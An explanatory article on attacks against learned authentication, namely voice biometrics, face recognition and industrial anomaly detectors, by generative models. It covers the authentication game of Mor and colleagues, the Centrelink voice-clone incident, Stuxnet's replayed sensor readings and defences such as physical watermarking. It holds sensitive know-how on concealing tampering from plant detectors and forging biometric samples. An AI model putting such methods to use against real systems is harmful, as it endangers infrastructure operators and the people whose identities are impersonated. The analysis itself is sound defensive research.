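# Learned authentication in critical infrastructure under attack by generative models

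## What learned authentication checks, and how a generative model attacks it

Learned authentication uses a trained model to decide whether data come from the claimed person, device or process. Banks and government offices use it to recognise callers by voice, phones use it to recognise faces, and industrial plants use it to judge whether sensor readings are consistent with normal operation. In a generative attack, someone tries to pass such a check with new data that another trained model has generated to imitate the genuine source.

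An intruder who can alter sensor readings on their way to a plant's control room can damage the machinery while the operators see normal readings. The malware Stuxnet lowered the rotation frequency of nuclear centrifuges and spoofed the readings that would have revealed it (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*). *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) points out that an intruder could now use a generative model to produce the normal-looking readings.

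The same thing can happen on a telephone line. In March 2023 a Guardian journalist used AI-generated speech and a customer reference number to get into a self-service account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* adds that the cloning tool was free and needed four minutes of audio. The clone passed the voice check, but the journalist used their own voice and account, so the test did not show how easily a thief could get a stranger's recordings and customer number.

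### Why operators chose learned checks

Cryptography establishes where a message comes from more directly, by having the sender sign it with a secret key. Much industrial equipment cannot do this. Most networks that control physical processes run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal departments and agencies. The equipment stays in service for decades and often runs continuously, and encryption can add delays that cause problems in safety-critical systems. Age is only part of the explanation. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of the industrial protocols "have been available for over two decades", but that various barriers have kept them from wide use.

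A learned monitor gets round the problem. It can work from a copy of the network traffic and asks nothing of the old devices.

Voice authentication spares people from having to remember secrets. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated in November 2026, tells callers that they need not remember a PIN or answer security questions. Callers who pass the check can complete several transactions without talking to an officer, according to the agency's *Making it easier to call us*. The Australian Taxation Office also had a security argument for its voice system, which Biometric Update quoted in 2017: passwords can be copied or stolen, whereas a biometric trait is "not able to be easily replicated". Voice cloning has made that argument much weaker, but the office still enrols callers, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). The US standards institute NIST, by contrast, forbids voice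 comparison in its authentication guidelines.

### How a learned check reaches a decision

On the Centrelink line, for example, a new caller says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. According to the government website Australian Government Architecture, the software builds a mathematical model of the voice, called a voiceprint, from a spectrogram, which charts a sound's energy across pitch and time. The three repetitions are the enrolment sample, whose size researchers write as k. On later calls, the person enters a customer number and says the phrase once, which gives a test sample of size n = 1. Any genuine recordings an attacker has obtained form the leaked sample, of size m.

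The software then computes a score for how well the new utterance fits the voiceprint, and accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. The threshold has to allow an imperfect fit, because no two measurements of a living person agree exactly. A fingerprint reading, for example, changes with the pressure and angle of the finger and with dirt, oil and humidity, according to Rutgers University course material.

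The system can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects, and the false match rate measures how often it accepts the wrong person. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The limit on false matches is deliberately stricter, since a genuine user can usually try again after a rejection.

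But the 1 in 10,000 figure applies to what the guidelines call a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own face or finger without disguise. For presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows the sensor a fake, tests should show that the system accepts fewer than 7%. If a system has defences against such fakes, the guidelines allow ten failures in a row before requiring a delay. If each try had a 7% chance of success and the tries were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time. Tries with the same mask are not independent, and NIST also requires a physical device alongside the biometric check, so a fake face alone should not be enough to gain access. Still, a buyer can learn very little from a product's false match rate about how well it resists deliberate imitation.

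An anomaly detector, which is a model of normal behaviour that raises an alarm when data depart from it, works in much the same way with the direction of the score reversed. Engineers train it on data from normal operation. In the type that Erba and colleagues study, the model receives the current readings and tries to reproduce them. For d sensors, let xᵢ be the measured value of sensor i and x̂ᵢ the value that the model returns. The difference xᵢ − x̂ᵢ is the residual, and the detector averages the squares:

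E = (1/d) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when E exceeds the threshold. The two measures of its quality are recall, the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of normal data it flags.

A detector in a plant that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about fourteen false alarms daily. Staff who have to investigate each one will want a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. NIST (2025) notes in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and that trying to meet all such demands together leaves models more open to attack. CISA considers detection against a statistical baseline highly effective in industrial settings, but only if the training period captures every mode of operation. Otherwise the detector may flag a restart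 after maintenance as sabotage.

If a generative model produces voices whose scores have the same distribution as the genuine caller's, no threshold can separate the two. A threshold that admits 95% of genuine attempts will also admit 95% of the fakes, and tightening it will reject both at the same rate. To tell them apart, the defender needs evidence that the score doesn't contain.

### Persons, devices and processes

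Learned authentication is most familiar as a way to verify people by voice, face or fingerprint, but it can also recognise devices. Tiny irregularities in a radio transmitter's components leave traces in its signal, and a trained model can use them to tell one transmitter from another of the same make. Behaviour can also identify a device. For networks without secure communication, CISA recommends watching the intervals between messages, because if a machine appears to transmit too often, an impostor may be sending messages in its name.

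Anomaly detection on physical processes is also a form of authentication, though engineers do not usually call it that and want it to catch burst pipes as well as forged readings. The detector tests whether readings come from the process it was trained on, which is the plant in normal operation. An attacker who tampers with the plant therefore has to impersonate a healthy process by making the disturbed one look normal. Mor and colleagues accordingly treat a face login and a hijacked plant sensor as instances of the same problem.

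Unlike a login, which is over in seconds, plant readings arrive around the clock, so the attacker has to keep up the imitation for as long as the tampering lasts. The readings also depend on one another. When a pump starts, the flow behind it and the level in the tank must change accordingly, so Erba and colleagues require a convincing fake to preserve the correlations between sensors and over time. However, an attacker with a foothold in the plant's network can eavesdrop on the data they need to imitate.

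### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns from examples which combinations of values are common in a kind of data and which are rare, and uses this to produce new examples. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code, which forces it to learn the regularities of the data. A diffusion model is trained on real data with added noise, which it learns to remove a little at a time. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new image or sound.

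Defenders and attackers can both use autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on normal plant data can detect abnormal readings because it reconstructs them badly, while it reconstructs normal ones well. Erba and colleagues gave their attacker an autoencoder that converts the readings of a plant under attack into readings that look normal. The attacker needs to know that the defender uses deep learning, but not the detector's design, internal values or threshold.

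Mor and colleagues warn against comparing a GAN's training to deceiving a learned check, with the discriminator as the defender. A GAN can succeed in training by memorising its examples, but an attacker who did the same would be detected as soon as the check required more observations than had leaked.

### Replay, adversarial examples and poisoning

The oldest way to deceive an authentication check is to replay recorded genuine data. The Centrelink phrase is the same on every call, so a clear recording of one login contains all the speech needed for the next. Passwords have the same defect, and NIST does not classify them as "replay-resistant" because the user supplies the same secret each time. Services Australia says its system can detect when a caller is playing a recording or pretending to be someone else. A recording also cannot produce a sentence the victim never said, or match a plant's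 data once the plant enters a state it was not in when the attacker made the recording. A generative model may be able to do both, so it threatens even checks that stop replay attacks.

Adversarial examples exploit a different weakness. They are inputs that differ only slightly from an original but cause a model to make a mistake. NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to mistake the wearer for another person. A human guard would still have recognized the wearer, whereas a good generated face or voice would deceive the guard too.

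Mor and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from generative attacks by what limits the attacker. Research on adversarial examples limits how far the attacker may alter the input, but not what the attacker knows. In a generative attack, the attacker may submit any input but has only a limited number of genuine observations. Developers can make a model less prone to errors on adversarial examples by adding such examples to the training data with the correct labels, though this somewhat reduces accuracy. This defence is likely to help much less against a faithful voice clone, because the clone has the features that the model rightly accepts in the genuine speaker.

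The literature uses these terms more loosely. Erba and colleagues call all their manipulated readings adversarial examples, including those from the autoencoder, and NIST classifies masks and deepfakes as evasion, along with the eyeglass frames.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. NIST lists detectors of abnormal network traffic among the systems that researchers have poisoned. An attacker who adds suitable traffic to the training data can make such a detector classify that kind of traffic as normal, so the later attack raises no alarm. Some systems keep learning while in use. The NIST guidelines let a biometric system update its stored template with samples from logins, so that it keeps up with changes in the user. A fake that passed could in principle enter the template this way and make the next fake more likely to pass.

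### In front of the sensor or behind it

A fake can reach the model by two routes. In a presentation attack, the genuine sensor records the fake, as when someone holds a mask or a screen in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the fake data enter the system after the sensor, for instance as a video file that software passes off as the camera's live feed. Defences against masks look for signs of paper, silicone or glass, but an injected video may contain none of these. NIST therefore also recommends verifying the integrity of the sensor and its device. Standards bodies have begun to treat injection separately too. For example, ISO/IEC's proposed *Biometric data injection attack detection* excludes the testing of presentation attacks from its scope.

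Records of real fraud seldom distinguish deepfakes shown to a camera from deepfakes that bypass it. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. NIST mentions masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people among the methods, but the total does not include separate counts for the two kinds of deepfake attack.

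On a telephone line, there is almost no difference between playing sound from a loudspeaker and sending it from a file. The microphone belongs to the caller, so the agency has no trusted sensor to protect, and both kinds of sound reach it through the same network.

An attacker would have to visit each instrument in a plant to deceive it physically, for example by warming a thermometer, so injecting false readings is more practical. Erba and colleagues model an intruder positioned between the controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and the central system that collects their reports. The attack depends on write access, the ability to change what a given sensor channel reports to the defender. An intruder who has compromised a single controller may have write access to only a few channels, and the attacks grew weaker as the number of channels fell.

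## How much leaked data an attacker needs: the authentication game

Mor and colleagues analyse authentication as a game between a defender and an attacker who each have a limited number of genuine observations of the source.

### The rules

Both players know which family of probability distributions the source belongs to, but not which member of the family it is. The defender receives the enrolment sample of k observations and commits to a rule for accepting or rejecting. The attacker, who knows the rule, then uses the m leaked observations to produce n fake ones. Neither player sees the other's data.

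Finally, the defender receives a test sample of n observations, which is genuine or fake with equal odds. The payoff is the defender's expected accuracy:

accuracy = ½ × P(accept, if genuine) + ½ × P(reject, if fake)

The defender tries to maximize the authenticator's accuracy, and the attacker tries to minimize it. Tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 0.5. For convenience, the game assumes that genuine and fake data are equally likely. The results carry over to any other odds, but equal odds make the figures look better than they would in service. Attacks on a real plant are rare, so even with an accuracy of 0.9, nearly every alarm could be false.

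### Why replay wins once m reaches n

If m is at least n, the attacker can submit n of the leaked observations unchanged. They came from the real source, independently of the enrolment sample, so they have the same distribution as a fresh test sample. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5, and neither a larger enrolment sample nor a better model can raise it. On the Centrelink line, where n = 1, a single leaked recording of the phrase meets this condition.

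If m is smaller than n, the attacker has to invent something. Let f(x|a) be the probability density of a genuine test sample x when the enrolment sample is a, and let g(x|a) be the density of a fake. The defender's best rule is to accept x whenever f is larger than g. The accuracy is then

accuracy = ½ + ¼ × E ∫ |f(x|a) − g(x|a)| dx

where E denotes the average over enrolment samples. The integral is 0 if genuine and fake samples have the same distribution and 2 if they never overlap, so the accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1. The best attacker makes this distance as small as the leaked sample allows. The distance depends on the enrolment sample, so it isn't enough for a fake face to look like a face. It has to look like the enrolled person.

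Mor and colleagues prove that the attacker's and defender's best strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender therefore loses nothing by moving first and letting the attacker see the rule.

### The Gaussian case

Mor and colleagues derive the best fake explicitly for Gaussian (bell-curve) sources, which the general theorem does not do. Each observation is a list of d numbers scattered around the source's true mean. Both players know how the numbers scatter but not the mean, and before seeing any data they regard every mean as equally likely. For simplicity, let the variance be 1 in each coordinate.

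The average of n genuine observations misses the true mean by a random error of variance 1/n. The defender's enrolment average ā misses it by an independent error of variance 1/k. For a genuine test sample with average x̄, the difference x̄ − ā therefore has, in each coordinate, the variance

1/n + 1/k.

The attacker has only the leaked average ȳ, whose error has variance 1/m. If the attacker gives the fake sample the average ȳ, the variance of the difference becomes

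1/m + 1/k.

Since m is smaller than n, a fake tends to lie farther from the enrolment average than a genuine sample. The defender should therefore accept a sample if the squared distance between x̄ and ā is below a threshold. The scatter of the test observations around their own average doesn't help, because it is the same for every source and the attacker can reproduce it perfectly.

The fake average should equal ȳ exactly. Given what the attacker knows, ā is distributed symmetrically around ȳ, with the highest density at ȳ. The defender accepts any average within a fixed distance of ā, so a fake average of ȳ has the best chance of being accepted, whatever that distance is.

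The attacker can draw n observations from a Gaussian with mean ȳ, then shift them all by the same amount so that their average is exactly ȳ. Without this shift, their average would miss ȳ by an extra error of variance 1/n, and its difference from the enrolment average would have variance 1/m + 1/n + 1/k.

The accuracy under best play depends on the sample sizes only through the ratios δ = m/n and ρ = m/k. With L = ln((1 + ρ)/(δ + ρ)), it is

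accuracy = ½ + ½ × [P(d/2, (d/2)·L·(1 + ρ)/(1 − δ)) − P(d/2, (d/2)·L·(δ + ρ)/(1 − δ))]

Here P is the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, which gives the probability that the squared distance falls below the threshold. The term with the plus sign is the share of genuine samples that the defender accepts, and the term with the minus sign is the share of fakes that it accepts. Multiplying k, m and n by the same factor does not change the result.

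When n = k = 5, d = 2 and one observation has leaked, the variance of the difference is 0.4 for genuine samples and 1.2 for fakes. The best rule accepts 81% of the genuine samples and 42% of the fakes, for an accuracy of 0.69. With four leaked observations, the fake variance falls to 0.45 and the accuracy to 0.52. Against the more obvious attack, the defender's accuracy would be 0.72 with one leaked observation and 0.59 with four. That attack does worse than replay even at m = 5, where the defender's accuracy against it is 0.57.

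A rule that rejects 19% of genuine samples would be useless in a control room. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall in the same example is only 22% for m = 1 and under 2% for m = 4.

The defender does far better when sources differ in many independent ways. The following accuracies come from the same formula, again with n = k = 5:

| Leaked observations (m) | d = 2 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
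| 1 | 0.69 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each coordinate gives the defender another chance to compare the two variances. In two dimensions, genuine samples often happen to lie far from the enrolment average, and fakes often happen to lie close to it. With a hundred coordinates, this random variation averages out. The last row stays at 0.50 because adding dimensions doesn't help against a replay.

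A larger enrolment sample also improves accuracy, within a limit. For m = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, accuracy rises from 0.59 with one enrolment observation to 0.69 with five, and would not exceed 0.77 however many were used. The defender can succeed even with less data than the attacker. For k = 1, m = 2, n = 5 and d = 100, accuracy is about 0.78.

Mor and colleagues see the effect of dimension as encouraging for faces, video and voices. That is plausible, but the proof covers only Gaussian sources. A face image has thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so one cannot infer the relevant d from the size of the file.

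### How far a leaked sample stretches

*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies a closely related game, in which the attacker must turn a set of genuine observations into a larger set that still passes as genuine. The verifier knows the true distribution exactly, as if the enrolment sample were infinite, and has unlimited computing power. For d-dimensional Gaussian sources with an unknown mean, the attacker can turn m leaked observations into about m + m/√d, where the added term is correct up to a constant factor. In 10,000 dimensions, a thousand leaked observations would yield only about ten more.

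That result strongly favors the defender, but an attacker can still pass the test without knowing the source well. In d dimensions, producing one extra observation takes about √d leaked ones, whereas learning the distribution to reasonable accuracy takes about d. For 10,000 dimensions, that is roughly a hundred observations compared with ten thousand.

Keeping the leaked observations unchanged and adding a few new ones is a poor attack in high dimensions. Axelrod and colleagues prove that it cannot work if m is much below d/log d. The new observations depend on the average of the old ones, and the verifier can detect this dependence unless the attacker also shifts the old ones.

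Axelrod, Garg and colleagues later derived the mean-matching attack in a different way and proved it exactly optimal in their own game (*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, 2022). They also showed that the surplus shrinks from about m/√d to about m/d if the attacker knows neither the mean nor the pattern of scatter. For essentially every source with d independent coordinates, the surplus cannot exceed the order of m/√d. The Gaussian limit therefore applies more broadly, at least to sources whose observations are independent.

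### Faces and handwritten characters

No formula exists for real data, so Mor and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, one as defender and one as attacker. On artificial Gaussian data, the networks came very close to the theoretical accuracy. The team then used faces from VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of people talking, and handwritten characters from Omniglot, which covers 50 alphabets. In both cases, the attacker had one leaked image and had to submit five, and the defender had five enrolment images.

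The comparison systems, both state of the art at the time, were ArcFace for faces and a Siamese network (which judges whether two images belong together) for characters. The table gives each defender's accuracy against three attacks: real images from another source chosen at random, the leaked image repeated five times, and five images from the trained attacker.

| Defender | Data | Random impostor | Repeated image | Learned attack |
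|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Faces | 0.998 | 0.598 | 0.526 |
| Trained in the game | Faces | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.822 |
| Siamese network | Characters | 0.994 | 0.509 | 0.785 |
| Trained in the game | Characters | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

ArcFace almost never confused two people. To reach an accuracy of 0.998, it must have accepted at least 99.6% of the genuine samples. If it kept the same threshold throughout, its accuracy of 0.526 against learned fakes means it caught only about one in twenty of them.

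With one leaked image and a test sample of five, the attacker has far too few images to guarantee that replay succeeds. Five copies of one photograph lack the variety of five real ones, and the defenders trained in the game mostly detected this, though the Siamese network rarely did. It performed better against the learned attack than against the repeated image, probably because the attacking network had trained against a different defender. An adaptive attacker who trained against the Siamese network might well have lowered its score of 0.785.

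The face defender trained in the game resisted imitation better but made more errors against random impostors, erring in about one trial in ten compared with one in 500 for ArcFace. At least one of its two error rates must therefore be above 10%, so it could not meet both NIST's limit on false matches and its recommended limit on false non-matches. The images were small, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the attacker was a network from 2020. The experiment is good evidence that a recogniser can be excellent at telling people apart yet barely able to detect imitations. The figure of 0.822 is weaker evidence of the trained defender's resistance, since a modern generator might do much better against it.

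### Where the assumptions give way

**Independent observations.** The theorems require each observation to be drawn independently from the source. If a tank's level barely changes in a minute, sixty readings taken in that minute are far from independent and may provide little more information than one. The effective values of m and n are then smaller than the number of readings. But dependence can also help the defender, who can check whether the order and timing of the readings fit the plant's present state. Mor and colleagues leave dependent observations as an open problem, which they consider particularly important for fake video and audio.

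In the Gaussian game, both sides know exactly how observations scatter. A real attacker has to learn this from data, and the surplus of m/d that Axelrod and colleagues found for unknown scatter indicates how much data that can take. But the attacker can learn how voices vary in general from recordings of other people. After training a generator on those, the attacker needs the victim's recordings only to specify which voice to imitate.

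**No outside information.** A pretrained generator is in a sense already part of the game, since it supplies the knowledge of the family that the theorems grant to both players. The result no longer holds when the generator gives the attacker a better model of the family than the defender has. With pretraining, recent speech systems need little data from the target. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the similarity between clone and speaker stopped improving at about four seconds of reference audio. For the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but with a full minute the system garbled much of the text. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), clones made from one sentence, from 16 sentences and from a speaker's whole set of recordings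 all scored above 0.70 on a speaker verification model.

These studies measured how similar the clones were to a voice, but did not test them against a defender trained to expect clones. The plateau may also help the defender, because if more audio no longer improves a clone, its remaining faults come from the generator, and a detector may be able to learn them. Still, m is a poor guide to safety if a few seconds of audio are enough. It also leaves out other data an attacker can use. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack called Foice that synthesises a person's voice from a single photograph of their face, without any leaked recordings.

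The defender in the game receives n observations and cannot request particular ones. A freshness test, in which the defender issues a new challenge and checks the response, changes the problem because old recordings may not contain the right response.

The authentication game gives the attacker one attempt, but many systems allow several. In *Authentication With a Guessing Adversary*, Naghibi, Oechtering and Skoglund (2015) consider an attacker who keeps guessing until a guess is close enough to the stored enrolment measurement. The average number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the measurement, at a rate that falls as the system becomes more tolerant. For a measurement equivalent to 100 fair coin flips, their formula gives roughly 2⁵³ guesses if the system tolerates ten mismatches, and about 2¹⁹, or half a million, if it tolerates 25. Information correlated with the enrolment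 measurement can reduce the number further. Limiting attempts therefore helps against blind guessing, but it does little against an attacker whose first fake has an even chance of being accepted.

The game also assumes that the defender has no copy of the leaked sample. This is reasonable for a bank, which can't know what recordings a thief has. But an operator who archives every sensor reading may have the same data the intruder copied, and could search the archive for a repeated stretch. The replay theorem then no longer applies. Axelrod and colleagues point out that an attacker whose data the verifier can see must learn the distribution, which for Gaussian sources takes on the order of d observations instead of √d.

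An attacker who steals the enrolment sample itself can match its average exactly, and a defender who checks only whether the distance from that average is small will accept the forgery every time.

### When the attacker may only alter data

Before the authentication game, researchers mostly limited how much the attacker could change the data. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013), the attacker starts with data from the wrong source and may change them only up to a set average distance. The defender then decides whether the result came from the right source, using only how often each symbol occurs. This work belongs to adversarial hypothesis testing, the study of statistical tests under deliberate interference.

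Suppose the genuine source produces ones and zeros equally often, while the attacker's source produces 30% ones. An attacker who may flip one symbol in five can raise the share of ones to 50%, and the defender cannot detect the change from the frequencies, however long the test is. An attacker who may flip only one in ten can reach only 40%, which a long enough test will almost always detect unless the defender sets an extremely strict limit on false alarms. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that an attacker can disguise in this way the "indistinguishability region".

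Barni and Tondi found that the attacker does better when both players know the source only from samples than when both know it exactly. Whether the players had the same sample or separate ones did not change the region. In the Gaussian game, by contrast, having the enrolment sample is a great advantage. The results probably differ because Barni and Tondi let the samples grow without limit, and very long samples from one source all show the same frequencies. A defender therefore cannot use their theory to judge how dangerous a leak of four observations is.

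Barni and Tondi (2017) extend the game in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* by letting the attacker also tamper with the defender's training data. They calculate a "blinding corruption level", the share of fake training data at which the defender can no longer reliably distinguish the two sources. Replacing genuine data with fake data does more damage than adding fake data. This result is relevant to biometric systems that update their stored templates from later logins.

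Mor and colleagues argue that generators are now so good that the only realistic limit on an impersonator is information. This seems right for an intruder who only needs the data to pass. It still makes sense to assume a limit on alteration when the fake must also serve another purpose. A spam message, for example, must still deliver its advertisement after the sender disguises it. Partial write access to a plant has a similar effect, since the attacker must leave some of the readings unchanged.

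### Why time favours a listener

An operator fixes n when designing the detector, but the leaked sample grows for as long as an eavesdropper listens. If a sensor reports once a second and the detector judges ten minutes of readings at a time, n is 600. The eavesdropper has 600 readings after ten minutes and 86,400 after a day.

This count overstates the attacker's progress because successive readings are so alike. The attacker needs separate stretches of data from each state the plant can be in, and some states, such as a restart after maintenance, may occur only once a year. But an attacker who can choose when to attack can wait for a state they have already recorded. If the rules of the game are fixed, collecting more data never hurts the attacker.

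The defender could respond by judging longer stretches of readings. At the extreme, the test sample would include every reading since the tampering began, so n would grow by one with each new reading. That would expose an attacker who had listened for a day and tampered for a week. But an attacker who had listened for a month could tamper for a month without repeating any readings, if the plant ran in much the same way throughout. Several weeks of undetected tampering may be enough for the attacker.

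People have the same problem with their voices and faces. Every public video adds to the leaked sample, and nobody can withdraw a recording that a stranger has saved. To keep n above m, a bank would have to demand more speech at each login than any attacker had collected from that customer. For a customer who has recorded a few podcasts, that would take hours. Retraining the model or enrolling the customer again doesn't help, because once m reaches n, accuracy under best play is 0.5 for every k. The defender has to add something that listening does not provide, such as a signing key or a freshness test.

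## Stuxnet's replayed readings and tests for live data

Stuxnet, the best-documented case of forged plant readings, did not need a learned model. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of gas centrifuges ran in linked groups called cascades. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, and *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by Langner (2013), reconstruct from Stuxnet's code what the operators would have seen.

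### Twenty-one seconds of normal readings

The earliest known version of Stuxnet, which someone uploaded to a malware scanning service in 2007, closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. According to McDonald and colleagues, the malware waited until the plant had settled into a steady state, which could take about 30 days. It then took 21 snapshots of the plant's signals, one second apart, and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Langner explains that the plant's control program kept running on these fake readings, but its commands no longer had any effect. The fake readings also reached the control room screens and any automatic alarms.

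Separate pressure controllers would have opened the relief valves as the pressure rose. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

An attack could last about two and a quarter hours, long enough for the loop to repeat some 380 times. In terms of the authentication game, the leaked sample had 21 observations and the test sample could have had several thousand. A search for repeated stretches should have found the loop quickly, since noise makes it unlikely that two stretches of 21 seconds match exactly. But an operator glancing at a screen, or an alarm with a fixed limit, judges each reading more or less on its own. A few normal readings are enough to pass such a check, provided the plant is supposed to be in the same state as when the attacker recorded them.

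The later version of Stuxnet raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop. It suspended the legitimate control program, so the stored speed values stopped updating. Since the speed is constant in normal operation, a display showing the old values would have looked right. This version did not replay any readings, although many accounts, including the one by Erba and colleagues, connect the forged readings with it. Langner calls that connection the most common technical misconception about the malware.

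### Why a recording can pass a statistical test

A detector that predicts each reading from the previous one is harder to deceive than an alarm limit, but a recording can deceive both. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, note that measurements replayed from a steady state are statistically correct and can get past traditional detectors.

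A plant with a single state variable shows why. Let xₜ be the state at time t, uₜ the controller's command and wₜ a random disturbance with variance 1:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

The gain a determines how much of the present state carries over to the next step. At a gain of 1.1, any deviation grows by 10% a step unless the controller corrects it. If yₜ is the reading that arrives, the detector computes the residual

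rₜ = yₜ₊₁ − a·yₜ − uₜ.

With genuine readings, the residual is just the disturbance wₜ. If the controller computes each command from the latest reading alone, it responds to a replayed recording with the same commands it issued during the recording. The residuals are therefore the recorded disturbances and have the normal variance, except for an odd value where the recording loops back to its start.

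The recording fails the test when a command changes for some other reason. If an operator raises the command by 3, the next genuine reading will be 3 higher than it would otherwise have been. The recorded reading will not include this increase, so the residual will be off by three standard deviations.

### An attacker who learns the plant

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who can supply that response. The attacker first watches the readings and commands for m steps and estimates the gain, then takes over both channels. The plant receives harmful commands, while the controller receives invented readings vₜ from the attacker's own simulation:

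vₜ₊₁ = â·vₜ + uₜ + w′ₜ

Here â is the estimated gain and w′ₜ is artificial noise with the same variance as the real disturbance. Because the simulation includes the controller's current command, the fake readings respond when an operator changes something. This is a generative attack even though the model has only one learned number.

The detector, which uses the true gain, now computes

rₜ = w′ₜ + (â − a)·vₜ.

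The residual variance is therefore 1 plus the squared error in the estimated gain times the mean squared fake reading. If the true gain is 1.1, the estimated gain is 1.0 and the mean squared fake reading is 25, the variance is 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.25 instead of 1.

The gap shrinks as the attacker observes for longer. The attacker can estimate the gain by least squares, choosing the value that best fits the observed steps. After m steps, the typical error is about 1/√(25m), which is 0.1 after only four steps and 0.01 after 400. At 400 steps the residual variance is about 1.0025, and in general it exceeds 1 by roughly 1/m.

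Longer testing exposes any remaining gap. A variance computed from n normal residuals has a sampling error of about √(2/n). With 20 residuals the error is 0.32, too large for the test to detect an excess of 0.25. With 800 it is 0.05, a fifth of that excess.

Khojasteh and colleagues analyse a detector that accepts a variance within a fixed tolerance of the normal value. With a tolerance of 0.1, the detector would eventually catch the attacker in the example, but it would never catch one whose estimate was within about 0.063 of the true gain. Their theorem guarantees at least a 90% chance of escape to an attacker who has learned from about 1,500 observations, which takes 25 minutes at one a second. The guarantee is cautious, since the typical error is only 0.02 after 100 observations.

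They also simulated a plant with a gain of 1 and the same tolerance. An attacker who had observed 400 steps succeeded almost every time once the test was long enough. An attacker who had observed only eight steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording, probably because the disturbances in a short recording may by chance be too weak or too strong, and repeating the recording never averages this out.

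The defender can do better than the variance test by checking whether the residual correlates with the reading, since the error makes the two rise and fall together. To detect an error of 0.01 at three times the sampling error, the correlation test would need about 3,600 readings, or one hour at one a second, while the variance test would need almost 2.9 million, or 33 days. The number of readings the correlation test needs grows in proportion to the number the attacker has observed, much as in the authentication game.

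These figures depend on the defender knowing the gain exactly. Khojasteh and colleagues justify this assumption by saying the operator has had much longer than the attacker to tune the controller. But the gain changes as pumps wear and pipes foul, and a defender whose own estimate was off by 0.01 couldn't reliably detect an attacker's error of the same size. If the attacker shared the defender's error, the false readings would fit the defender's model better than the real ones. Real plants also have many interacting variables, which give the attacker more to learn. Khojasteh and colleagues extend the analysis to linear plants with several variables and to nonlinear plants with one.

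### A secret signal in the commands

Physical watermarking tests whether a machine's readings are live. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it. Mo and Sinopoli first proposed this as a defense against replay attacks in 2009, and *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) developed it further.

In the example, say the watermark has variance 0.25. A replayed reading reflects the old watermark, while the detector subtracts the new one. Both end up in the residual, so its variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. An attacker who knows the gain exactly but can't see the commands also raises the variance, because the invented readings lack the response to the watermark.

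The watermark also disturbs the plant. With a linear controller, a watermark of variance 0.25 makes the variance of the plant's state 25% larger. A stronger watermark exposes a fake sooner but makes the plant less steady. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) offers a way to calculate both effects for nonlinear plants and to add the watermark without redesigning the controller or detector. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (2022) describes an implementation of watermarking on WADI, a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) warn that the loss of control quality may be unacceptable, especially in safety-critical systems.

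The more serious limitation is that the watermark must stay secret. An attacker who reads the command uₜ and puts it into the simulation automatically reproduces the plant's response to the watermark, so the residual again shows only the error in the estimated gain. Khojasteh and colleagues conclude that watermarks that depend on secrecy fail against such an attacker. Stuxnet's early version had this kind of access, since it sat between the control program and the plant's inputs and outputs. But it replayed a recording, so a watermark could have exposed it if a machine outside its reach had checked for it. A watermark is still useful because it forces the attacker to obtain the commands and model the plant rather than just replay a recording.

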